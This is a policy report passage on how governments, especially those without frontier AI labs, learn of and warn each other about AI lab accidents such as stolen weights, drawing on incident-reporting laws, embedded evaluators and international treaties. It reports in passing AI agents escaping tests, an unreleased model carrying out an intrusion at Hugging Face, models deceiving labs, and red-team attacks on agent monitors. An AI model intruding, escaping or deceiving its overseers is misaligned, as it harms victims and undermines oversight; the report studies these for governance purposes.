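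| Internal models | Partly | Yes | Yes | Not under the Interim Measures; possibly under the cybersecurity rules |
| Near misses | Some security breaches, under the Code | Only some deception by a model | Same as California | Not as such |
| Passing reports to foreign governments | Allowed under a confidentiality arrangement | Not among the listed recipients | Unclear | The Interim Measures are silent |

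None of the three Western laws requires the recipient to warn a foreign government, and neither do China's Interim Measures.

### A stolen model, before anyone is hurt

Suppose that on 1 February 2027 an American lab discovers that an intruder has copied the weights of one of its best models, which it sells in the United States and Europe. Network records suggest that the copy went to a server in another country. Nobody has used the copy to hurt anyone yet.

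California does not require a lab to report stolen model weights unless the theft results in death or injury, or the model itself deceived the lab to help the copy get out. The state does require a report within 24 hours when a developer discovers that "a critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk to life, but on a literal reading the theft is not such an incident until someone is hurt. New York uses the same wording, so it does not require a report either.

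The New York legislature's original 2025 bill covered thefts that raised the risk of serious harm, as Winshell describes, and would have required a report within 72 hours. The final version replaced the bill's definition with California's.

In Europe, a lab that has signed the Code must report the theft to the AI Office by 6 February. If the lab has not released the model and uses it only for its own research, it could argue that the Act does not apply. A Chinese lab in the same position would probably have to report within four hours if the authorities considered the loss serious enough.

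Now suppose the thief uses the copy in March to shut down a hospital abroad, and a patient dies. Nothing in the California or New York definitions limits them to deaths in the United States. If the lab learns of the death and its cause on 10 March, it must report to New York by 13 March and to California by 25 March, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority if more lives are in imminent danger. These reports would come more than five weeks after the lab discovered the theft, and only if the lab found out that its model was involved.

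The government of the country with the hospital might have heard nothing until then. If the country is in the EU, the AI Office has known about the theft since early February and could have passed the warning on. If it is Brazil or Kenya, a warning depends on somebody's goodwill. Such a country could follow the EU's approach and make incident reports a condition of selling a model to its public. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement California's law, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect many governments to want reports when models cause serious harm within their borders. A country with a small market would have less leverage than the EU, because a lab could stop selling there.

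Employees might also report an incident themselves. California's whistleblower rules count a theft of weights that leads only to property damage as a critical safety incident. The law protects staff who handle such risks if they warn the state attorney general or a federal authority of a specific and substantial danger to the public, but it does not mention warnings to foreign governments. New York's law has no whistleblower protections, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

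### What labs have promised

AI labs have made few voluntary commitments to report to governments. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute looked for company policies on reporting serious incidents and found none at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Two of them had made narrower promises to governments. Anthropic said it would notify a US government entity if a model needed stronger protections than those of the company's second safety level, and Google DeepMind said it would "aim to share" information if a model reached a dangerous capability level that posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

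Both promises depend on what a model can do, so an accident doesn't trigger either. If someone stole a model that Anthropic had already reported as needing stronger protection, the promise would not require Anthropic to report the theft.

The Chinese company Z.ai claimed more in its own answers to the institute's survey: a round-the-clock duty roster, a named incident commander and a protocol for reaching the relevant government agencies within 24 hours.

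Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed an agreement to share some information with one another through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It covers flaws in models, dangerous capabilities, and threats involving unauthorised access to models. In the stolen-weights example, rival companies might therefore hear of the theft even though neither American state has a right to be told. The Future of Life Institute found the details of how the agreement works unclear. The forum plays no part in mandatory incident reporting, according to NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides from a May workshop at the US government's standards institute.

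The institute's survey predates the accidents of 2026, and labs may have changed their policies since. Anthropic's briefing of the White House in October shows that a lab will sometimes inform its government even if it hasn't published a promise to do so.

### Bills in Congress

Three major federal proposals were pending in early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a release, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the labs.

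A national regulator would be better placed than a state office to warn another country, since it would work alongside the diplomats and intelligence agencies that already talk to foreign governments. California and New York can each designate a federal reporting rule that is at least roughly as strict as their own, and a lab that follows the federal rule then complies with the state's too. New York, unlike California, would still require a copy of each report at the same time as the federal authorities receive it.

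### The proposal for a 24-hour report

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a much wider duty to report. Before releasing a frontier model, a lab would write a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. Afterwards, any event that weakens a claim in that document would count as an incident. The lab would have to report it to a government agency immediately, and within 24 hours of discovering it at the latest.

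For example, a lab might claim that its model cannot help a technically skilled person without security training attack critical infrastructure. If the lab then finds such a person using the model to learn how to attack an electricity substation, the claim is false and the lab must report it, even if nobody loses power.

The main advantage of this approach is that the lab does the hard thinking in advance. Ortega compares it with a definition from the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) that covers events that "could plausibly lead to" serious harm. That definition includes near misses, but an engineer on call at night may not know whether an odd event could plausibly disrupt a water plant. Checking the event against a list of written claims is easier.

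Other dangerous industries in the United States already work this way. Nuclear plants must report many events that are only precursors to an accident. In 2024 one operator notified the regulator because a backup containment structure had been out of order for eight hours, although there was no sign of an imminent meltdown. Nuclear operators have between one and 24 hours to report an event, depending on its severity. Laboratories that work with genetically engineered organisms must report an escape from containment within 24 hours, and airlines must report accidents immediately.

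In the stolen-weights example, the lab would probably have to report the theft by 2 February. Its security case would almost certainly rely on safeguards that make the model refuse dangerous requests, and a thief can remove those from a copy. After receiving the report, the agency could coordinate an emergency response, and later investigate the cause and order all relevant labs to fix similar weaknesses.

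The proposal has gaps, some of which Ortega acknowledges. A lab that makes fewer claims has fewer incidents to report, so the agency would need to review each document before release. Ortega leaves open how much evidence it takes to "weaken" a claim. For lab accidents, the biggest gap is that the duty begins only when a lab releases a model, so the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face would have had no security case. Ortega notes that labs could in principle write security cases for internal models too, which looks essential after the events of 2026.

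### Are early reports worth the trouble?

Labs and regulators have good reason to object to short deadlines, because the first account of an accident is often wrong. The slides from the NIST workshop list reporting deadlines that "don't allow for thorough analysis" as a common pitfall. OpenAI's first statement on Hugging Face, for example, left out the four compromised accounts at other services. A foreign government that acted on it might have disconnected the wrong systems or relaxed too soon.

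Broad definitions also create work. If a government office had received all 9.2 million records that Anthropic's automated search flagged, its staff would have missed any that mattered. Ortega's test would exclude most flags, because most odd events do not weaken any claim about national security, but nobody has tried the test on a real lab's records.

The best way to deal with unreliable first reports is to ask labs to report in stages. Under the EU Code, a lab sends an initial report within the deadline, updates it every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days after that. The Future of Life Institute's summary of the Code lists the details a lab must provide, including a timeline, the harm, the affected parties and the root cause. A report is not an admission of wrongdoing under the Code, so a company's lawyers have less reason to hold it back.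 California and New York let a lab amend its first report but do not require it to.

Staged reports can still raise false alarms, so a government that receives an early report should check its networks before taking drastic steps. The NIST slides warn against assuming that a duty to report can replace the capacity to respond. A 24-hour deadline achieves little if the report sits unread over a weekend. Ortega suggests telephone lines and mailboxes that staff monitor around the clock, like those at the American nuclear regulator.

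A first report need not take long to write. The California and New York forms require only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Neither form requires the lab to name the countries where the effects might appear. A lab could often add that in a sentence, even if it had to guess from a server's address, and the office would then know which governments might need a warning.

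## What can a government find out without the lab's report?

If a lab doesn't report an accident, a government can still learn of it from outsiders stationed in the lab, victims, records of computing use, or its own testers and spies. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how well the US government could detect AI threats to national security. It recommends placing government auditors in the labs, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. It also recommends that officials regularly interview lab employees and staff a hotline with people trained to recognise an AI emergency.

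Outside evaluators from private organisations moved into Anthropic and OpenAI in autumn 2026 at the companies' invitation. The US government has not sent inspectors of its own, though the SAFE AI draft in Congress would have it do so.

### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Their role would include checking that the company keeps its safety commitments and "report[ing] incidents", according to the passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). The passage does not specify who would receive those reports.

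Anthropic announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). It gave six METR employees company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can require the evaluators to redact certain sensitive findings but cannot veto publication.

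People inside a lab can see accidents that ordinary testing misses. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. The dates support this. METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, about two weeks before the break-in, and OpenAI's unreleased research model carried out most of the intrusion.

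Evaluators can also check whether a lab would notice an accident. In an exercise published in March, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and found several new weaknesses. A similar exercise at OpenAI, published in October, also found new ones. Even a request for records can help, since Anthropic found its January incident while gathering material for METR.

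The right to publish had its first big test on 5 November, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. This bears on accidents because the loss-of-control scenario that Wasil and colleagues described starts with AI speeding up a lab's own research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to say that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

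Redactions mattered less in an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. But the pilot looked at the risk of agents misbehaving inside the companies, and a study of how fast a lab is improving its models is probably worth more to competitors.

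### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would be able to detect it.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful actions.
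- Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on site.
- Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings.

OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay in publication. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's more detailed terms. OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

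The rule about employees could matter in an accident, because the first sign of one may be an engineer's remark. If an evaluator had heard over lunch about the agent that OpenAI staff saw online in late May, they would have needed the company's confirmation or other evidence before publishing anything about it.

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. Gyges is more critical of the Anthropic version, arguing that METR has too few staff, that it is too close to the people it examines and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees. Gyges was writing before the evaluators moved in, and METR has since shown that it will tell the public when Anthropic withholds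 evidence. But Anthropic can still end METR's access.

Evaluators who have the right to publish their assessments don't necessarily have a duty to warn foreign governments of an accident. An evaluator who sees an AI agent escape needs a contact who can be reached at any hour, and permission to call. A redacted report published two months later may help prevent the next accident, but it comes too late to help the victims of this one. Governments that negotiate with labs over evaluators should ask for an emergency exception to the confidentiality rules.

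### A British request for the full report

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee on business and science in Britain's House of Commons, asked Anthropic for the full version of METR's redacted report. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, saying that the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

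In a reply the same day, also titled *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne argued that information kept from the public can still be shown in confidence to a committee that has to judge the risks to its own country.

This request came from Parliament, and White did not say whether the British government's own testers had seen more. But Britain has a well-equipped testing institute and a working partnership with Anthropic. A country with neither has little reason to expect that it would learn more from a letter than Parliament did.

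### Government testing institutes

Several governments run institutes that test advanced models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before and after release and works with the National Cyber Security Centre and defence science agencies, according to the British government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*.

Labs can give such institutes a lot of access. CyberScoop reported that, during work on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI gave the British institute unpublished prototypes of its safeguards, models with no guardrails and access to its internal safety monitoring models. Anthropic gave American and British government researchers access to Claude at different stages of development.

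Testing shows what a model can do. If a government's institute has tested a model that is later stolen, the government can quickly estimate how good a hacking tool the thief now has. But testing doesn't reveal the theft, and the institute may never get access to a model that a lab keeps for its own research.

An institute's testing can also stop at a bad time. After the accident in its own tests, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI could not resume most of its testing until around 1 October, about eight weeks after it reported the accident. By then it had tightened controls on internet access and started monitoring its tests in real time.

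Testing may become harder. AISI's December report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), found that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

Countries without a frontier lab can get some of this knowledge through partnerships. In May 2026 AISI announced an agreement with its Australian counterpart to share research findings, and in June Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on working together to understand and manage the risks of advanced AI. Nine countries and the European Union also founded an international network of institutes in November 2024. Kenya, which has no frontier lab, was a founding member. The members set out to cooperate on research and testing methods, so the network gives a small state experts to consult but no right to a lab's records.

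### Victims and cyber response teams

Most countries have a national cyber response team that collects reports of attacks and helps victims recover. Thailand's team, ThaiCERT, relayed OpenAI's news to Thai readers in July. In many places the law requires important organisations to report serious attacks. The EU's NIS2 directive, for instance, requires operators of essential services to send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident. These duties fall on the victim, so they apply wherever the lab is and whether or not it cooperates.

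The victim's records can show which addresses an intruder used, what it took and what tools it left behind. A response team that compares records from many victims may also spot a pattern that none of them could see alone. In one of the Irregular tests, Anthropic's model scanned some 9,000 targets. Each owner could easily have dismissed the scan as routine internet traffic, but a team with records from hundreds of them could have seen that the scans came from one source.

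The records rarely show whose agent was responsible. Even Hugging Face, which recognised that its intruder was an AI system, could not tell whose it was. Labs could help by giving response teams a list of the network addresses that their tests use and a contact who answers at night. The list would miss intrusions relayed through an account at another company, as the one at Hugging Face was.

Response teams also depend on victims noticing an attack, and several victims in 2026 did not. If nobody has used stolen weights yet, there are no victims to report anything.

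### Records of computing power

Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that it is hard to hide from the company that owns the machines. Governments could use that company's records to learn who is building large models and where. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments track computing resources.

In 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that companies report every three months on models trained with more than 10^26 operations and on computing clusters that could theoretically perform more than 10^20 operations per second. A cluster exactly at that limit would need at least a million seconds, or about 12 days, to train a model that large. In January 2025, before the rule was adopted, President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

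A government could use such records to decide which labs to watch, but not to learn what happened inside them. The records would be even less useful for finding a stolen model, because running a model takes far less computing than training one, and a thief who rented a few servers would look like any other customer.

The records become more useful once an investigator knows where to look. If an attack came from a rented server, the state where the server is located can order the cloud company to identify the customer and preserve the data. Ireland and Malaysia, for example, have large data centres but no frontier lab.

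### Whistleblowers and intelligence services

In Wasil and colleagues' 2024 scenario, some employees worry that their company's new system threatens national security, but they don't know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. That is less of a problem now, because California's law names the authorities an employee can approach, and the EU's AI Office has run an online channel for confidential tips since November 2025.

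An employee can reveal what nobody outside the lab can see, including warnings that managers ignored. But governments can't count on this, because most employees know only part of what happened, and someone who only suspects an accident may take weeks to decide whether to risk their career by reporting it.

The risk is greater for an employee who wants to warn another country. American trade secrets law protects people who disclose a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official to report a suspected violation of the law. That protection doesn't cover disclosures to foreign officials. An engineer in San Francisco who called the Brazilian embassy about a stolen model could be sued or even prosecuted.

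Intelligence services can learn of an accident without anyone volunteering the information. They can intercept communications, follow hacking groups and watch the criminal markets where stolen weights might appear for sale. If a lab and its government both wanted to conceal a theft, a foreign intelligence service might be the only way for anyone else to find out. But few countries have services capable of this, and those that do may hesitate to warn a hospital or a bank if the warning would reveal how they got the information. None of the 2026 accidents is publicly known to have been discovered this way.

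### What is left for a state without a frontier lab

| Source | Who holds the information | What a state without a lab can get |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside labs | The lab and the evaluators | Published findings, after redactions |
| Testing institutes | Governments with access to the models | Findings that a partner chooses to share |
| Cyber response teams | Each country, for its own networks | Everything its own victims report |
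| Computing records | Cloud companies and the states where their machines stand | Records from data centres on its territory |
| Whistleblowers | Lab employees | An occasional tip, at some legal risk to the employee |
| Intelligence services | Mostly large states | Whatever its own service or an ally's finds and passes on |

A state with a small budget should probably start with the response team, because it is the only source in the table that every state can control. Suppose a thief uses a stolen American model to extort a hospital in Kenya. The hospital reports the attack, and the national response team traces it to rented servers in a second country. Kenya asks that country for the customer's details and asks a partner institute whether the attack resembles the behavior of any model the institute has tested. With luck, investigators could identify the model within days.

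Kenya's investigators would still be starting after the attack. The sources that could have revealed the theft beforehand, such as evaluators and employees, are inside the lab, and Kenya has no regular access to them. Partnerships with better-informed states and help from outside experts can narrow this gap. METR, for example, already gives technical assistance to the European AI Office.

### Spying and trade secrets

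Labs and their governments have good reason to object to foreign monitoring, because a government that secretly watches a lab for accidents uses much the same methods as one that wants to steal its models, and the lab cannot tell the difference. If the host state discovers the monitoring, this may lead to a diplomatic dispute and tighter secrecy, which would make later warnings less likely.

Inviting outsiders also creates risks, because thieves can try to steal secrets from them instead of from the lab. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents at METR itself. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security afterwards.

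A lab can protect sensitive information by admitting only agreed third parties and having them share conclusions instead of raw data. Anthropic says it has an arrangement of this kind because some information relevant to safety would be useful to criminals or competitors. The evaluators can further reduce the risk of leaks by restricting what each of them knows. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

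The drawback is that other people have to take the evaluators' word, as Byrne's committee found. This is a serious problem when judging how fast a lab is progressing, because the evidence is complicated and METR's own researchers were unsure how to interpret it. It is less serious in an accident. To protect its hospitals, a government needs to know when the accident happened, which network addresses were involved, which software is vulnerable and roughly what the model can do. Very little of that would help a competitor train a better model. Attackers could use a list of unrepaired software flaws, but response teams already handle such lists in confidence.

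Labs could therefore let evaluators pass these facts to foreign governments while keeping training methods secret, but finding evaluators whom both sides trust would be hard. A Chinese lab is unlikely to admit METR, and an American lab is unlikely to admit a Chinese institute. If no third party is acceptable to both sides, one government would have to give the information directly to the other.

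## Do states have to warn each other of accidents, and do they?

No treaty requires a government to warn other governments of an AI lab failure. Treaties do require such warnings for nuclear accidents, chemical accidents and disease outbreaks, and some lawyers argue that older, more general rules about harm between states already apply to AI. Even where the duty is clear, governments have often been late to warn others. They have tended to be prompt when they expected other countries to find out anyway. This is discouraging for AI because a lab failure is hard to detect from abroad.

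### The duty not to harm a neighbour

Much of the general law goes back to two cases, one about a smelter and one about a minefield. Fumes from the smelter, at Trail in Canada, damaged land across the border in Washington State. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held that no state has the right to let anyone use its territory in a way that causes "injury by fumes" in another. Cyber Law Toolkit's *Transboundary harm* treats this as the most significant ruling on the subject. A private company ran the smelter, but the tribunal held that Canada had to make sure the company behaved.

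In 1946, two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and 44 sailors died. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1949 that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the approaching ships. It relied partly on every state's "obligation not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" against the rights of other states. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), identifies two conditions for this duty in the judgment. The state must know of the danger and be able to do something reasonable about it. Lawyers call this standard due diligence, which requires a state to make a proper effort but not to succeed.

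Albania's duty to warn looks like a good precedent for AI, because a government that knows an agent on servers in its territory is breaking into foreign hospitals can easily send a warning. But the duty applies only if the government knows of the danger, and a government that has never made labs report accidents can often truthfully say it did not. Even OpenAI took about a week to connect its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion.

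An 1872 ruling weakens that excuse. After the American Civil War, the United States claimed damages from Britain for letting British shipyards supply warships to the Confederacy. Britain argued that it owed only the care that governments ordinarily take at home. The tribunal disagreed, because a neutral state also had a duty to amend its laws when they were insufficient. The United States won that case, and by the same reasoning it could not blame its silence about an accident on gaps in its own reporting laws. However, the tribunal was applying a particular treaty about neutrality, and other states never accepted its definition of diligence as a general rule.

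### The 2001 draft articles

The closest thing to a general duty to notify is in the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001). The commission is a body of legal experts that drafts and codifies international law for the UN General Assembly. Its articles cover lawful activities that risk causing significant harm in another state, including those with only a small chance of causing a disaster. "Significant" harm must be more than detectable but need not be serious.

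Article 17 requires the state where an emergency begins to notify any state likely to be affected "without delay and by the most expeditious means". According to the commentary, "without delay" means as soon as the state learns of the emergency. The state must also share all the relevant information it has. Under Article 16, it should already have contingency plans that include an early warning system, with national contact points to receive warnings.

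Two other provisions would suit AI well. When a private company runs the dangerous activity, Article 5 and its commentary expect the state to regulate and monitor the company rather than run the activity itself. Article 14 lets a state withhold industrial secrets and information vital to national security, but the state must still share as much as it can, such as a general description of the risk and the type and extent of possible harm. A host state could therefore keep a lab's training methods secret and still tell its neighbours which systems were in danger.

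States have not turned the International Law Commission's articles on preventing cross-border harm into a treaty. The commission's record of the project, *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, lists no agreement based on them. Courts do treat some of the articles' content as customary law, which binds states without a treaty, but mainly for pollution and other environmental harm.

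### Does the law reach a lab's software?

The main obstacle is that Article 1 covers only harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". The commission wanted to exclude harm from monetary and social policy, but its commentary also requires that the activity itself have a physical quality and that the harm result from that quality. A stockpile of weapons, for example, is covered because it might explode by accident, not because somebody might later use the weapons in a war.

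The harm from a stolen model comes from the thief's choices, just as the harm from the weapons does once somebody decides to use them, and nothing physical has leaked from the lab. A leaked list of software flaws raises the same problem, and a faulty update that leaves a security hole in foreign programs may have no physical effect at all. The best case for coverage is an escaped agent that shuts down equipment in a foreign hospital, because a patient's death is plainly physical. A lawyer could add that data travel as signals through real machines, but the argument for coverage still looks strained given the commentary's wording.

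Some governments reject the limit to physical harm. Costa Rica's official position is that the duty to prevent harm across borders extends to non-physical harm, including harm that people cause through information technology. The Tallinn Manual, an unofficial guide by experts to the law on cyber operations, also says that harm from such an operation need not involve physical damage or injury, according to Cyber Law Toolkit.

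The Corfu Channel rule avoids this difficulty, since an intruder can violate another state's rights without damaging anything. In 2015, government experts at the UN agreed on a voluntary version for computers, under which states should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts involving information technology. A 2021 report explained that a state counts as knowing if it is aware of the activity or another party has notified it in good faith, and that it need not monitor everything on its networks.

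This norm would help only a little in a lab failure. It gives the victim a reason to notify the host state, but the victim needs the host state to notify it. The norm also concerns wrongful acts, which is an awkward way to describe an accident. And if a thief runs a stolen American model on servers in a second country to attack a third, the territory being used is the second country's. The United States might then have no duties under the norm, even though it would know the most about the model.

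France, Estonia, Finland, the Czech Republic and Costa Rica regard due diligence in cyberspace as binding law, but other states do not. Most states have published no position on international law in cyberspace. *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (Khotcholava, 2026) notes that only 37 had done so by October 2026.

Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* says that due diligence arguably already applies to AI agents, which would require states to try to prevent harm abroad even when an agent simply malfunctions. It concedes that states are usually responsible only for harm they could foresee, and that agents may be unpredictable. That objection has been weaker since the summer of 2026. Under the 2001 articles, foreseeability depends on what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known, and after OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures, a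 government would struggle to argue that an agent's escape from a test was unforeseeable.

Another argument is based on human rights. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states must protect life against non-human threats as well as human ones, including threats that start on their territory and kill people elsewhere. It bases the cross-border part of this duty on an Inter-American Court of Human Rights opinion about environmental damage, which it extends to AI by analogy. The argument supports regulating labs more strongly than it supports a rule about who must warn whom, although warning people is an obvious way to protect them.

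The International Law Commission may settle some of this. It took up due diligence as a general topic in 2025, and its first report, dated March 2026, surveys cyberspace along with other fields. In a speech to the commission, *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law*, Oyarzábal (2026) warned that equating due diligence with the prevention of cross-border harm could reduce it to what the 2001 articles already contain. But if the commission adopts a broader version, it will have to explain how that version fits with those articles. The 2001 articles took about four years to write, so governments shouldn't wait for the answer. An affected state already has a respectable legal argument, which is strongest where the host government knew of a continuing attack from its own soil and kept quiet, but no court has tested it on an AI accident.

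### Nuclear and chemical accidents

Specific treaties leave less room for dispute. Five months after the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, states adopted two conventions at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body for nuclear safety and inspections. One of them, the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, covers public and private facilities and activities, including reactors, fuel plants, waste sites and the transport of radioactive material. It applies when an accident has released or may release radioactive material across a border in an amount that could matter for safety in another state.

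The state must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and every state that is "or may be physically affected", but the convention sets no deadline in hours. It also specifies the contents of the warning: the time and place, the facility, the presumed cause, the likely course of the accident, the character of the release, the weather, measurements, and any protective steps. More than 110 states have joined. The convention doesn't give the IAEA a right to inspect the site, so in practice compliance is checked by other countries' radiation monitors.

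The IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) lets a state ask any other member for experts or equipment, directly or through the IAEA, even if the accident began elsewhere. The state it asks must quickly decide whether it can help, but may refuse.

European countries added a faster network, the European Community Urgent Radiological Information Exchange (ECURIE), under a 1987 decision. A member that intends to protect its own population from a radiological emergency must promptly tell the European Commission and any member that might be affected. The Commission then forwards the message to all members. The trigger is well chosen, because a government that tells its own citizens to stay indoors can hardly assure its neighbours that nothing is wrong. Since 2001 members have also been able to send voluntary messages about smaller events, and have sent more than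 20.

The 1992 Convention on the Transboundary Effects of Industrial Accidents covers sites that hold more than set quantities of dangerous substances. If an accident at one of these sites has happened or is imminent, and it affects or could affect another country, the host state must notify affected members without delay through agreed contact points. The convention has 42 parties, mostly in Europe. The United States and Canada signed but never ratified it.

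In November 1986 a fire at a warehouse of the Swiss company Sandoz washed chemicals into the Rhine, which flows on into Germany. No official had started the fire, but according to the International Law Commission, the Swiss government acknowledged that it had not shown due diligence in regulating its pharmaceutical industry. A state affected by an accident at a foreign AI lab would most likely make a similar complaint, that the lab's government had supervised a private company too weakly.

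### Disease outbreaks

The International Health Regulations bind almost every country and have the most developed rules on when to give a warning. States rewrote them in 2005. Annex 2 contains a short list of diseases that a state must always notify to the World Health Organization (WHO), even if it has a single case: smallpox, polio from the wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS. For other events, officials answer four questions:

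- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

Two yes answers are enough to require notification, so officials can be obliged to warn the world about a disease before it has a name or has crossed a border.

The amended regulations, as published by the Council of the EU, give a state 24 hours to notify WHO after it has assessed an event. A separate rule allows up to 48 hours to assess urgent reports. Under the UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*, the 24 hours for a listed disease start when the case is confirmed. Officials who strongly suspect a case but have no laboratory result may discuss it with WHO but don't have to. Much of the delay can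 therefore occur before the 24 hours begin, as it can with the labs' own reporting deadlines.

WHO can use news stories, doctors' messages and other unofficial sources without waiting for a government to report. It can then ask the government to verify them, and the government must send an initial reply within 24 hours. If the government will not cooperate and the risk is large enough, WHO can share what it knows with other countries.

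WHO's members amended the regulations in June 2024, after talks that nearly collapsed. The amendments kept the 24-hour deadline but created a higher level of alert called a pandemic emergency, along with a committee to help states carry out the rules and a mechanism to help pay for it. They took effect for most states in September 2025, but the United States, where the labs behind the 2026 accidents are based, had rejected them.

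| System | What triggers a warning | Deadline | Who receives it | How others can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Notification Convention | A radioactive release, actual or likely, that could matter for safety in another state | "Forthwith" | The IAEA and states that may be affected | Their own radiation monitors |
| ECURIE | A member's plan to protect its own population | Promptly | European Commission, which alerts all members | Radiation monitors; members must share later readings |
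| Industrial Accidents Convention | An accident, or imminent threat of one, at a listed kind of site | Without delay | Members that may be affected | Mostly their own measurements, for example of river water |
| International Health Regulations | A listed disease, or two yeses to four questions | 24 hours after assessment | WHO | Unofficial sources, then a request to verify |

### How governments have behaved

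The Chernobyl reactor exploded at 1:23 a.m. on Saturday, 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not tell neighbouring countries. On Monday morning, a worker at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away, set off a radiation alarm, and staff at first suspected a leak at their own plant. Measurements elsewhere and the wind direction then pointed to the Soviet Union. When Swedish diplomats asked Moscow, Soviet officials denied knowing of an accident. Soviet television broadcast a brief announcement that evening, about 68 hours after the explosion. Poland, which had detected the radiation itself, started giving children iodine the next day to protect their thyroids.

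The record since then is better but uneven. Japan told the IAEA about the emergency at the Fukushima plant on the day it began in March 2011, but it could not have hidden the emergency, since the world was watching the earthquake and tsunami on television.

A state can try to warn its neighbours of an accident and still miss the one that most needs to know. In June 2008 Slovenia quickly reported a coolant leak at its Krško nuclear power plant. No radiation escaped the plant. ECURIE, the EU's radiological alert system, sent its first ever alert, which every EU member received. But nobody directly told Croatia, which belonged to the system and whose border is 15 kilometres from the plant, and many Croatians heard the news from foreign media. Some other countries reportedly received a message that labelled the leak an exercise.

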